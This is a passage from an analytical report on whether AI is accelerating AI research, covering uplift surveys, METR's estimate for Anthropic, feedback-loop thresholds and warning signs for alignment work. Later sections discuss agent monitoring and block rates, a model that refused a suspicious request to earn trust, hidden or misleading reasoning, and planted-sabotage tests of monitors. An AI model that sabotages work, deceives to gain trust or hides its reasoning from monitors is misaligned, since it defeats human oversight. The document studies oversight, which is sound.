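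Smaller experiments might not solve the problem. AI researchers told Forethought that some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps much more when training uses a lot of computing power. It adds that past software progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly, so estimates based on that period may credit researchers with gains that depended on more computing power.

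Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against the view that limited compute would prevent such an explosion. Estimates from manufacturing typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI could make researchers faster and cleverer as well as more numerous. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of its median. If that is even roughly right, better researchers can achieve a lot with the same compute.

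Forethought also argues that more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same hardware. A sceptic can reply that better algorithms also lead companies to train more capable models, so an experiment close to the frontier still needs as much computing power as before. But over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it didn't.

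This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, but not against one of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same decade and could have partly made up for the shortage. Forethought settles on a range that corresponds to 0.83 to 1. It gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which it defines as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without new hardware.

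### What a fourfold speed-up implies

We can now apply these formulas to the 4x that Anthropic's research staff reported in March 2026. The table shows how much faster the laboratory's research would go with fixed computing power, depending on what the 4x meant:

| What "4x" means | Effective labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All their work is four times as productive | 4× | 1× | 1.81× | 2× | 2.31× |
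| AI tasks fill half the current week, and all the extra work is fully valuable | 2.5× | 1× | 1.51× | 1.58× | 1.68× |
| AI tasks filled half the week before AI and still do | 2× | 1× | 1.38× | 1.41× | 1.47× |
| AI tasks filled half the old week, and its mix of work is fixed | 1.6× | 1× | 1.25× | 1.26× | 1.29× |

The same 4x is therefore consistent with research being anywhere from no faster to 2.3 times as fast. Without the case of no substitution, the range is about 1.25 to 2.3. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about what respondents meant by 4x, and much less comes from uncertainty about the elasticity, σ, so a clearer survey question would narrow it more than a better estimate of σ.

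The first row best fits the poll's wording, but the lower rows show what would follow if respondents were instead thinking of their coding.

These figures also assume that twice as much research produces twice as much progress. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains that it might not, because two research teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one team would, whereas a factory with twice the inputs can always make twice as much of the same product. If doubling research output made progress only 1.5 times as fast, the 2x in the first row would become 1.5x.

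Cunningham and colleagues ask whether a gain of this size could make AI progress self-sustaining, so that it kept accelerating without more people or machines. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for that to happen. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when the benefit of AI was unclear, and the release of Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

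They consider 4x very likely an overestimate and note that research output rises by less than the speed-up on people's tasks. If a fourfold gain in labour only doubled research output, as in the table's first row with an elasticity of 1, the average gain would be about 4% per point. However, the recent gain could be higher than the average. If the first eight points had brought only a 1.2x gain and the last eight the rest of the 4x, the recent gain would be about 16% per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point is probably increasing, though nobody has measured how fast.

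Some alignment research might lose less of its uplift to the compute bottleneck because it uses small models. In Anthropic's August experiment on ten known failures, each attempt needed about half an hour on one graphics processor. With an elasticity of 1, if computing power had a weight of a tenth instead of a half, a fourfold gain in labour would multiply output by 3.5 instead of 2. This advantage wouldn't extend to work that has to study the largest models, and it wouldn't reduce the hours that people spend checking whether a result is right.

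## Whether AI progress itself has sped up

If AI makes researchers several times more productive, models should be improving faster than growth in computing power and staff can explain. We can check this without relying on researchers' estimates of their own productivity, but we need a good measure of what models can do.

Public data up to September 2026 show capabilities rising at a fairly steady rate. In November, however, METR concluded from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, mostly because of AI.

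### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index by collecting results from many benchmarks and jointly estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. This lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, much as chess ratings let us compare players who have never met. The units are arbitrary, but as a guide, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

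Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen by roughly 14 to 16 points a year. AI uplift to researchers is unlikely to explain the change in 2024, because coding agents had barely arrived. So a faster rise in the index isn't enough to show that AI is speeding up research.

Data preparation can also create a false acceleration. For example, a company that starts releasing small updates more often may seem to be progressing faster. Epoch AI prepares its data in four ways, one of which removes this effect by drawing straight lines between successive record-holders. Epoch AI fits eight curves, including a straight line, to each version of the data, and its main conclusions hold for all four versions.

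We can also compare the index with what older trends would predict. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result to a third each year. They estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 times the natural logarithm of the combined growth:

| Source of progress | Growth per year | Index points per year |
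|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4× to 5× | 9 to 10.5 |
| Better algorithms | 3× | 7 |
| Both | 12× to 15× | 16 to 17.5 |

The total is slightly above the actual pace, so we don't need extra help from AI to explain the index's rise. If AI had doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the index should have risen by at least 23 points a year. But the calculation is rough, since it would also have predicted at least 16 points a year before 2024, when the index rose by only about eight. A recent speed-up would also be easy to miss, because if the pace of algorithmic progress had doubled in June 2026, it would have added less than two points by September.

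### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

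Anthropic measures its progress with its own version of the Epoch index. To test for acceleration, METR compared the slope of model scores over time before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is now about twice as fast, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

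Anthropic's own earlier estimates were lower than METR's. As thezvi reports, the system card for Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes unreleased models, Infobae explains, so the difference doesn't show that progress sped up again in between. All these figures exceed the 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year.

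With public models alone, thezvi argues, one could still claim that scores jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. That is harder to claim with three more, unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the comparison has to date released and unreleased models in the same way. Suppose an unreleased model is planned for release a year after an older model came out, and scores 16 points more. If we date the new model from the end of its training, three months before its planned release, the gain seems to have taken nine months instead of twelve, and the pace looks a third faster than it was.

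METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speedup. If Anthropic's models gained 12 points a year in that period but the normal pace was 15, a later pace of 23 is 1.9 times the slow pace but only 1.5 times the normal one.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thinks these can't explain why it has lasted. METR estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. After Anthropic's redactions, much of the published reasoning consists of ruling out alternatives, which is convincing only if METR considered all of them.

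Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may depend on how we apply the 80% figure. If the old pace was 1 and the current pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, which is just short of doubling. If the threshold requires only that the overall pace has doubled and that AI is the main reason, Anthropic has reached it. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR says she thinks it has. The uncertainty about the pace matters more than the threshold's wording, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the current pace implies that AI has multiplied progress by between 1.2 and 2.1.

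In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands relative to its policy.

### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

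Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its next generation. That month, Naam estimated that the feedback loop from better AI to faster AI research would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

These claims are compatible because Amodei is describing how fast AI is improving now, while Naam is asking whether it would keep improving without more people and machines. METR's findings support Amodei's claim for Anthropic, but his claim was about the whole industry, and the public index showed no such change by September.

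Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining progress, a 15% gain in research productivity per index point, comes from multiplying three quantities. Their product has to be greater than 1:

- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines people, computing power for experiments and computing power for agents. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1.
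- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional rise in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. They have almost no direct evidence about it.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** This is the 6.5 from the index calculation above, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

Each point therefore has to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Suppose instead that each point raises it by 9%. A one-point improvement then leads to better algorithms worth another 0.6 points, which lead to 0.34 more, and so on, for a total that approaches 2.4 points. If the number of people and the amount of computing power keep growing as before, the loop also makes the long-run pace 2.4 times what it would be without AI's help.

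| Extra research effort per point | Points gained in the next round | Long-run pace, relative to no loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% to 3% (5 to 10 times too weak) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1× to 1.25× |
| 4% (staff are 4× as productive, but research output only doubles) | 0.26 | 1.35× |
| 9% (research output rises fourfold) | 0.6 | 2.4× |
| 15% or more | 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

The first row puts Naam's estimate on Cunningham and colleagues' scale, although he may have calculated it differently. A loop that weak would make progress at most a quarter faster in the long run. METR's central estimate implies that AI has already made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which falls between the second and third rows. So either the loop at Anthropic is stronger than Naam thought or some of the speed-up will fade.

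The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. With the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the 9% in the third row would exceed it. If research effort has instead been growing fivefold a year, perhaps because laboratories now run so many agents, the threshold would rise to about 23%. In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper's main conclusion is that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

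Even a loop above the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. If one step of training uses half the computing power and AI reduces that to almost nothing, training needs about half as much computing power as before. Further work on that step then saves very little, and progress depends on the half that AI hasn't improved. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

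### Why large uplift might leave the index steady

METR's result applies to one company. Across the industry, researchers report large gains while the public index rises at about the same rate as in 2024. Delay may explain part of the difference, because a researcher's discovery has to go into a training run, and the company then has to test and release the model. Anthropic's strongest evidence of acceleration comes from models it hasn't released, and other companies may have similar models. Companies could settle this by publishing index scores for all their internal models, dated by when training ended.

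Uplift might also be making up for slower growth in staff or training compute. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If a laboratory's staff growth slowed from threefold to 1.5-fold while AI doubled each researcher's output, its research labour would still triple and the index wouldn't change. Slower growth in training compute could hide uplift in the same way, and outsiders have little data on it since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and agents, and how fast each is growing.

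Research problems also get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, research effort has to keep growing to maintain a constant rate of progress. Without counting the feedback loop, a permanent fourfold rise in effort would eventually add about nine points to the index, a little more than half a year's progress at the recent pace. The index would rise faster for a while and then return to its old slope. A lasting acceleration requires uplift to keep growing, and to tell whether it does, companies would need to measure it the same way for several generations of models.

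If computing power is the bottleneck, researchers with faster agents will have more experiments ready than they can run. Laboratories could check for this by measuring how long finished experiment code waits for a machine and whether teams with more computing power gain more from the same agents.

People may also exaggerate their gains. The twelvefold gain from Anthropic's October Slack polls was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. That could still be consistent with a doubling of progress. Under the previous section's formula, with fixed computing power and an elasticity between 0.7 and 1, a twelvefold gain in labour would make research 2.5 to 3.5 times as productive. And if Anthropic's progress came from the mix of sources in the table above, algorithmic progress would have to become about three times as fast to double the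 index's pace, because training compute isn't growing faster. But the polls are weak evidence, and Anthropic's experiments probably used more computing power too, so the rough agreement may be a coincidence. A trial that gave some researchers the new model and others Mythos 5 would better test whether their output had doubled.

Finally, the index may measure the wrong abilities. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to speed up progress on such tasks first. METR therefore warns that its figure may exaggerate the overall improvement at Anthropic. The figure could also be too low, because a benchmark index would show little of the gain if AI mainly helped researchers give models better judgement.

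A measure that keeps the task fixed would avoid some of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. If AI were speeding up this kind of research, the yearly factor should rise. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time and wants other companies to do the same, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*AI #196*). Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next piece of text. Companies would also have to publish how much computing power each model used, so that the effect of better algorithms could be separated from that of bigger training runs. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, so it would miss any acceleration in the later stages that turn a text predictor into an agent.

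## Which readings would warn that the window is opening or closing

A doubling in a company's rate of progress is a late warning, because evaluators can measure it only once the faster models exist. Someone deciding where to direct human alignment work would prefer a reading that changes a year or two earlier. Uplift is an obvious candidate, since it should rise as the tools improve. How much warning it gives depends on how it grows as automation approaches.

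### How much warning uplift gives

Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of research completely and does it almost instantly. Amdahl's law then simplifies to:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

If AI's share of the work took no time, a laboratory would be 2x as fast with AI doing half the work, 5x at 80% and 20x at 95%. In practice AI takes some time too, so a laboratory that is really twice as fast at the work it did before AI has handed over more than half of it. At that point, automation is further along than 2x may suggest.

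How soon the rest follows depends on how *f* rises. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, assumes that it follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. Each time effective compute multiplies by a fixed factor, the laboratory moves down one row:

| Steps past the halfway point | Share automated | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2× |
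| 1 | 73% | 3.7× |
| 2 | 88% | 8.4× |
| 3 | 95% | 21× |
| 4 | 98% | 56× |
| 5 | 99.3% | 149× |

Kwa guesses that the factor is between about 4.5 and 67. He assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency fivefold, for a combined 13-fold. At that pace, each step would take 7 to 20 months, and going from 2x to about 20x would take roughly two to five years.

Kwa estimated that AI had automated 25% to 50% of AI research and development by January 2026, which implies an uplift of only 1.33x to 2x. But his model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. He spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact date, but it shows that a modest uplift is compatible with automation within a few years.

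The S-curve also assumes AI takes over tasks gradually. If the remaining half of the work depends on one missing ability, such as judging which results to trust, uplift could stay near 2x for years and then jump. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project thinks something like this is plausible. He suggests that "epistemics and alignment" may improve more slowly than technical skill and hold back the uplift trend. Uplift would then level off because people couldn't trust the agents' work, and a planner might wrongly conclude the agents had stopped getting more capable.

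### From uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project used to base its forecasts on METR's time horizon. Kwa points out that changing one assumption, whether growth in the horizon speeds up, could move the forecast from 2028 to 2049. In its delayed update for the second quarter of 2026, the project gave the most weight to coding uplift and also used time horizon and AI company revenue.

The forecast is for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A simple version of the method needs three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, gives these medians: coding uplift is now 2x, uplift minus one doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. The method subtracts one because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so only the part above one is a gain.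 The waiting time is then:

months left = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (current uplift − 1))

If uplift started at a more cautious 1.5x, it would be 2x after 5 months, 3x after 10, 5x after 15, 9x after 20 and 17x after 25. It would reach 20x after about 26 months, but halfway through that time it would be only 4x.

The next table shows how many months remain with other starting points and doubling times:

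| Coding uplift today | Doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 22 | 31 | 56 |
| 1.5× | 18 | 26 | 47 |
| 2× | 15 | 21 | 38 |
| 4× | 9 | 13 | 24 |

If uplift is 2x and we mistake it for 1.5x, our predicted date is too late by the time it takes uplift minus one to double. An error in that doubling time matters more because it scales the whole wait. The final uplift threshold matters least. The project's full model sets it at 32x instead of 20x, which adds less than four months if uplift minus one doubles every five months.

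The doubling time is also hard to measure. The project's main evidence is that the uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That would mean uplift minus one doubled about every two months, or every 3.5 months after adjusting for Mythos Preview being ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. But the 1.25x figure is a median from heavy users of Claude Code, and the 4x figure is an average from a different survey. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to other forecasters who think growth is slower.

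He argues that even if staff exaggerate, the trend is right unless they exaggerate more over time. That is true if they always overstate their gain (the amount above 1x) by the same factor, such as two or three. But near 1x, a small error in the uplift figure has a large effect on the number of doublings. If the true starting figure had been 1.1x instead of 1.25x, the gain would have doubled almost five times in the rise to 4x, instead of three and a half times.

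Other surveys imply slower growth. Technical workers in METR's survey recalled a rise in value from 1.3x to 2x over a year, which means uplift minus one doubled about every seven months. They predicted 2.5x a year later, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 20 months. Kwa's model also implies exponential growth, because uplift minus one rises exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute on his S-curve. His ranges give a doubling time of 5 to 14 months, although he models all AI research, not just coding.

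Another problem, raised by a reader of the update, is that an uplift of 20x for people working with AI doesn't establish that AI could manage without them. If the last 5% of the work is indispensable and only people can do it, a company that fired them would produce nothing. The project's full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, whereas Kwa's model assumes that it never quite will. So even with a perfect uplift series, we would need separate evidence that agents can do the last part of the work.

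The project's three methods gave similar dates. According to the project, this is somewhat encouraging, but its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

### When a planner would have to act

A funder may need two years to recruit researchers and build a programme that should be running before an Automated Coder arrives. Coding uplift two years beforehand would be only 1.7x with a five-month doubling time, but 4x with a nine-month one. In spring 2026, estimates of uplift at Anthropic covered this whole range, from the Redwood Research author's 1.55x to the staff's 4x, so the funder couldn't have used them to tell whether it was time to start.

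Events at Anthropic in 2026 give a rough test of whether uplift can warn of faster progress. A March poll put uplift at 4x. That spring, the company estimated that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", as Redwood Research quotes it, or about 40x. The Redwood author guessed that about 5x would be enough. Even if the uplift above 1x doubled every five months, going from 4x to 40x would take about a year and a half. But METR judged that by October, seven months after the poll, Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

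If METR's uncertain estimate is about right, Anthropic had the evidence of uplift but greatly underestimated what it meant for progress. A company that wants to use uplift as a warning sign should therefore publish how it converts uplift into an estimate of progress, and correct that conversion as evidence arrives.

### Signs that the window is opening

The window opens when agents do alignment research that researchers can rely on. Signs more specific than uplift would show this directly, and the most important is whether agents' methods work on the models companies release. The one production test from Anthropic's April experiment showed no clear gain. Several successes on tests the agents hadn't seen would be much stronger evidence than one, particularly if the company also published the failures.

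Expert acceptance of agents' papers would be a good sign of automation in research that has no score to improve. For acceptance to count, the agents would have to choose the submissions themselves, and reviewers shouldn't know who wrote them. The number of submissions matters too, because if reviewers accept a poor paper 5% of the time, a developer that submits 20 poor papers has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

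Agents should also need less help with long tasks. At OpenAI, most successes on four- to eight-hour tasks up to July involved a human intervention, though unaided success has since risen. Interventions will also fall if researchers stop checking, so a company should track the defects they miss. Chan and colleagues propose taking random samples of agents' code, data analyses and training logs, then recording how many defects each contains, how serious they are and how much human review the work had received. A fall in interventions would probably mean that agents were getting better if defects also fell, but it would mean that people were giving up control too early if defects rose.

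Finally, safety teams should report rising value uplift. Chan and colleagues consider staff surveys and AI evaluations the easiest ways to compare progress in safety and capabilities research. They also want more evaluations built around safety work, such as interpretability and red-teaming.

All these signs would become more likely if AI systems got better at judging what to try next. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste in preliminary results from P-Zero Research. These results cover only tasks with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence about alignment questions without such answers.

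### Signs that it is closing

The window closes when models become able to do catastrophic harm, so whether there is enough time depends on how fast capabilities research moves relative to alignment research. Suppose that at the old pace, alignment research needed six more years and dangerous models were eight years away. If AI then made alignment research 1.5 times as fast and capabilities research three times as fast, alignment research would take four years and dangerous models would arrive in less than three. Alignment research would no longer finish in time, even though AI had sped it up.

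AI agents doing research without human supervision would be another sign. According to Globaia's summary of METR's visit to Anthropic, agents can't yet make major advances on their own in the most important steps of training, although staff see early hints of this. A clear warning would be an improvement that an agent proposed, tested and added to a company's main training run without a person selecting it.

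As a simple supplement, Chan and colleagues suggest keeping a regularly updated list of the actions agents may take without approval. A longer list could mean that agents are more capable or that the company is less cautious. Either change would reduce human control, so the list is useful even when we can't tell which happened.

Faster overall progress is another warning sign, and METR's October estimate suggests that Anthropic may already be showing it. But a jump in benchmark scores can be a false alarm. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that a company can't sustain.

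The window could also close if people can no longer tell what agents are doing. A model's written reasoning now often reveals its intentions, as when the saboteur's reasoning showed that it had refused a suspicious request in order to earn trust. If models stopped writing such thoughts down, or wrote misleading ones, the same refusal would look like good behaviour.

Anthropic has published figures on how it monitors its agents. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and that an online monitor checked every action before it happened. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Business Today says this system flags one or two transcripts per thousand. Together, these figures imply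 that people in this process read about one transcript in every one or two million.

The block rate doesn't show whether the agents behave well, because a monitor that catches nearly all sabotage and one that misses most of it could both block one decision in 47,000. Chan and colleagues suggest telling an agent to sabotage experiments in a realistic test environment and counting how often the company's systems catch it. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 60% from one model to the next, that would be a warning even if the block rate hadn't changed. The test has limits, because a model that sabotages on instruction may behave differently from one that does so without being told to.

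### Safety's share of computing power

How a company divides its computing power gives some evidence of whether alignment research is keeping up. During the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work.

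The two figures are shares of different totals, although Ghaffary presents them as a range in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. If AI-driven work is part of the larger total, it makes up at most half, because otherwise its safety portion alone would exceed 6% of that total.

Suppose agents drive a quarter of a company's research, and safety gets 12% of that work and 4% of the rest, or 6% overall. If agents later drive half of the research and neither share changes, safety's overall share rises to 8%, even though the company hasn't given safety a higher priority in either kind of work.

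Anthropic calls the estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A single week may be unusual, as the weeks after OpenAI's July security incident were. A fall in safety's share over several quarters would mean more than one low week, but even then the amount of safety research could be growing. If a company triples its research computing power while safety's share drops from 6% to 4%, safety research gets twice as much computing power as before.

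The boundary between safety and capabilities work is also unclear. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies try to relabel their projects. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. Under their approach, a company would probably report a lower safety share than under its own definition, but it would find it harder to raise that share by renaming teams.

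### The signs together

Most of these signs have no agreed thresholds, so the warning levels below are illustrative. Safety's share of computing power and the two kinds of uplift each need at least two readings taken the same way.

| Sign | Latest reading | What would count as a warning | Likely false alarm | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opening:** agents' alignment methods work on production models | No clear gain in one published test | Several methods succeed on unseen tests | A company reports only its successes | AI companies |
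| **Opening:** experts accept agents' research | Experts rejected both papers by Kirgis and colleagues' agents | Blind reviewers accept most of a fixed batch | One acceptance among many submissions | Independent evaluators |
| **Opening:** agents need less help on long tasks | 35% unaided success on OpenAI's four- to eight-hour tasks in October | Over 80%, with no rise in defects | Researchers delegate easier tasks or stop checking | AI companies |
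| **Opening:** value uplift rises in safety teams | None published | The gain doubles between identical surveys | Staff count extra work of little value | AI companies |
| **Closing:** capabilities research gains more than alignment research | No comparison published | The gap widens between identical surveys | Gains in capabilities are easier to notice | AI companies |
| **Closing:** unsupervised research appears | No fully autonomous work at Anthropic in August | Agents' own ideas enter a main training run without human selection | A company loosens its rules but agents haven't improved | AI companies |
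| **Closing:** AI doubles the pace of progress | Overall pace about 2× at Anthropic in October, 80% of the speed-up due to AI | The faster pace lasts for several more models | One unusually large training run | AI companies and METR |
| **Closing:** agents become harder to monitor | No catch rate published with Anthropic's August figures | Monitors catch less planted sabotage | The new test is harder than the old one | AI companies |
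| **Closing:** safety's share of research compute falls | 6% at Anthropic in one week of July | The share falls for several quarters | A new definition or an unusual week | AI companies |

Some signs that the window is closing may appear before the signs that it is opening. At Anthropic, AI seems to have considerably sped up work on well-specified tasks, while experts still reject agents' open-ended research. If this continues, the window could be short or might never open for the parts of alignment research that most need judgement.

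### When a measurement stops working

A measurement that no longer works may sometimes be a warning itself. METR's late-2025 trial lost participants and tasks because developers didn't want to work without AI. This could mean AI had become very valuable to them, but people also dislike giving up tools that only make work more pleasant. In the first trial, most developers kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed the group down.

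Developers' refusals to work without AI would be more informative if METR offered several rates of pay and recorded how many developers turned down each one. If the pay they required rose from year to year, reliance on AI would be growing. The existing trials can't show this because METR paid much less in the second one.

A near-perfect test score is just as ambiguous. The model may have the ability the test was meant to measure, the answers may have leaked into its training data, or the test may have left out the hard part of the job. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

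A low score on a test is evidence that automation is some way off. Once every model passes, the test no longer provides that evidence, but the passes don't show that automation is close either. This happened to Anthropic with Opus 4.6, when it fell back on a small staff survey. METR asked the company to report other evidence that would give earlier warning. It would help to have a replacement ready before every model passes. For example, a company could commit to introducing a harder test once any model passes 70% of the current one, and run both for a while so that their results can be compared.

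### Efficiency and spending

Kwa's note also gives a reason to track algorithmic efficiency. He names two main uncertainties in forecasts of automation: how fast algorithms are improving and how much automation each gain in effective compute brings. A company could reduce the first uncertainty by measuring how much computing power it needs each year to reach the same result.

If efficiency normally triples each year, at twice the pace it would improve ninefold, because the company would make two years' progress in one. The measurement also works after a benchmark's top score reaches 100%, since the company can still measure how efficiently it reaches a lower score.

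The cause of a gain is harder to establish. Some algorithms help more when training runs are larger, so a company can appear more efficient just because it bought more chips. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale 30 times larger. A company would have to test old and new methods at several scales to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of larger training runs.

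Spending might change earlier than efficiency, because a company has to pay for its agents' computing power before their research produces anything. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking computing power as a share of all research spending. If a company spends $2 billion on researchers and $8 billion on computing power, the share is 80%. If it then spends another $10 billion running agents, the share rises to 90%.

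A bigger training run or higher chip prices would also raise the share, so the total should be broken down into training, experiments and agents. Even a rise in spending on agents shows only that the company expects them to be useful. That could be an early warning if managers are right, but they can get caught up in the same enthusiasm as their staff.

### Who should see the readings

AI companies hold most of the data on automated research, and Toner and colleagues describe the public evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases". A company can stop publishing a measurement when the result becomes embarrassing, which is also when outsiders most need it.

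OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown that same weekend. The US policy proposals on Noahpinion also call for disclosure, and are meant to be worthwhile even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It is easier to make that case for disclosure than for a ban.

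Some data may be too sensitive to publish. For example, details of agents' attempts to sabotage a company's research could reveal weaknesses that attackers could use. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build systems for companies to report confidentially on such incidents, AI's role in major decisions, and how they use their money and computing power. Governments could then publish totals for the whole industry, which would protect individual companies but could hide one that was far ahead of the rest.

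Embedded evaluators could look for that company. Anthropic plans to host people from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. They will check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the share of research that Claude leads. Unlike readers of a published report, they could sample work records themselves or ask why a series of measurements had ended. Their independence still depends on what they may publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed.

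People still have to decide what to do with better information. Anthropic's policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role. The Institute for Progress proposes setting thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources into making automation safer or into wider use of existing AI. If the thresholds were agreed beforehand, people could act on a warning without first arguing about what it meant.

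But companies have a reason to manipulate any reading that can trigger restrictions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls for an independent auditor to verify how companies use their computing power. Each company would record every job's computing time, along with details such as the model and data involved. In supplements on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that this basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

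### How a deliberate slowdown changes the readings

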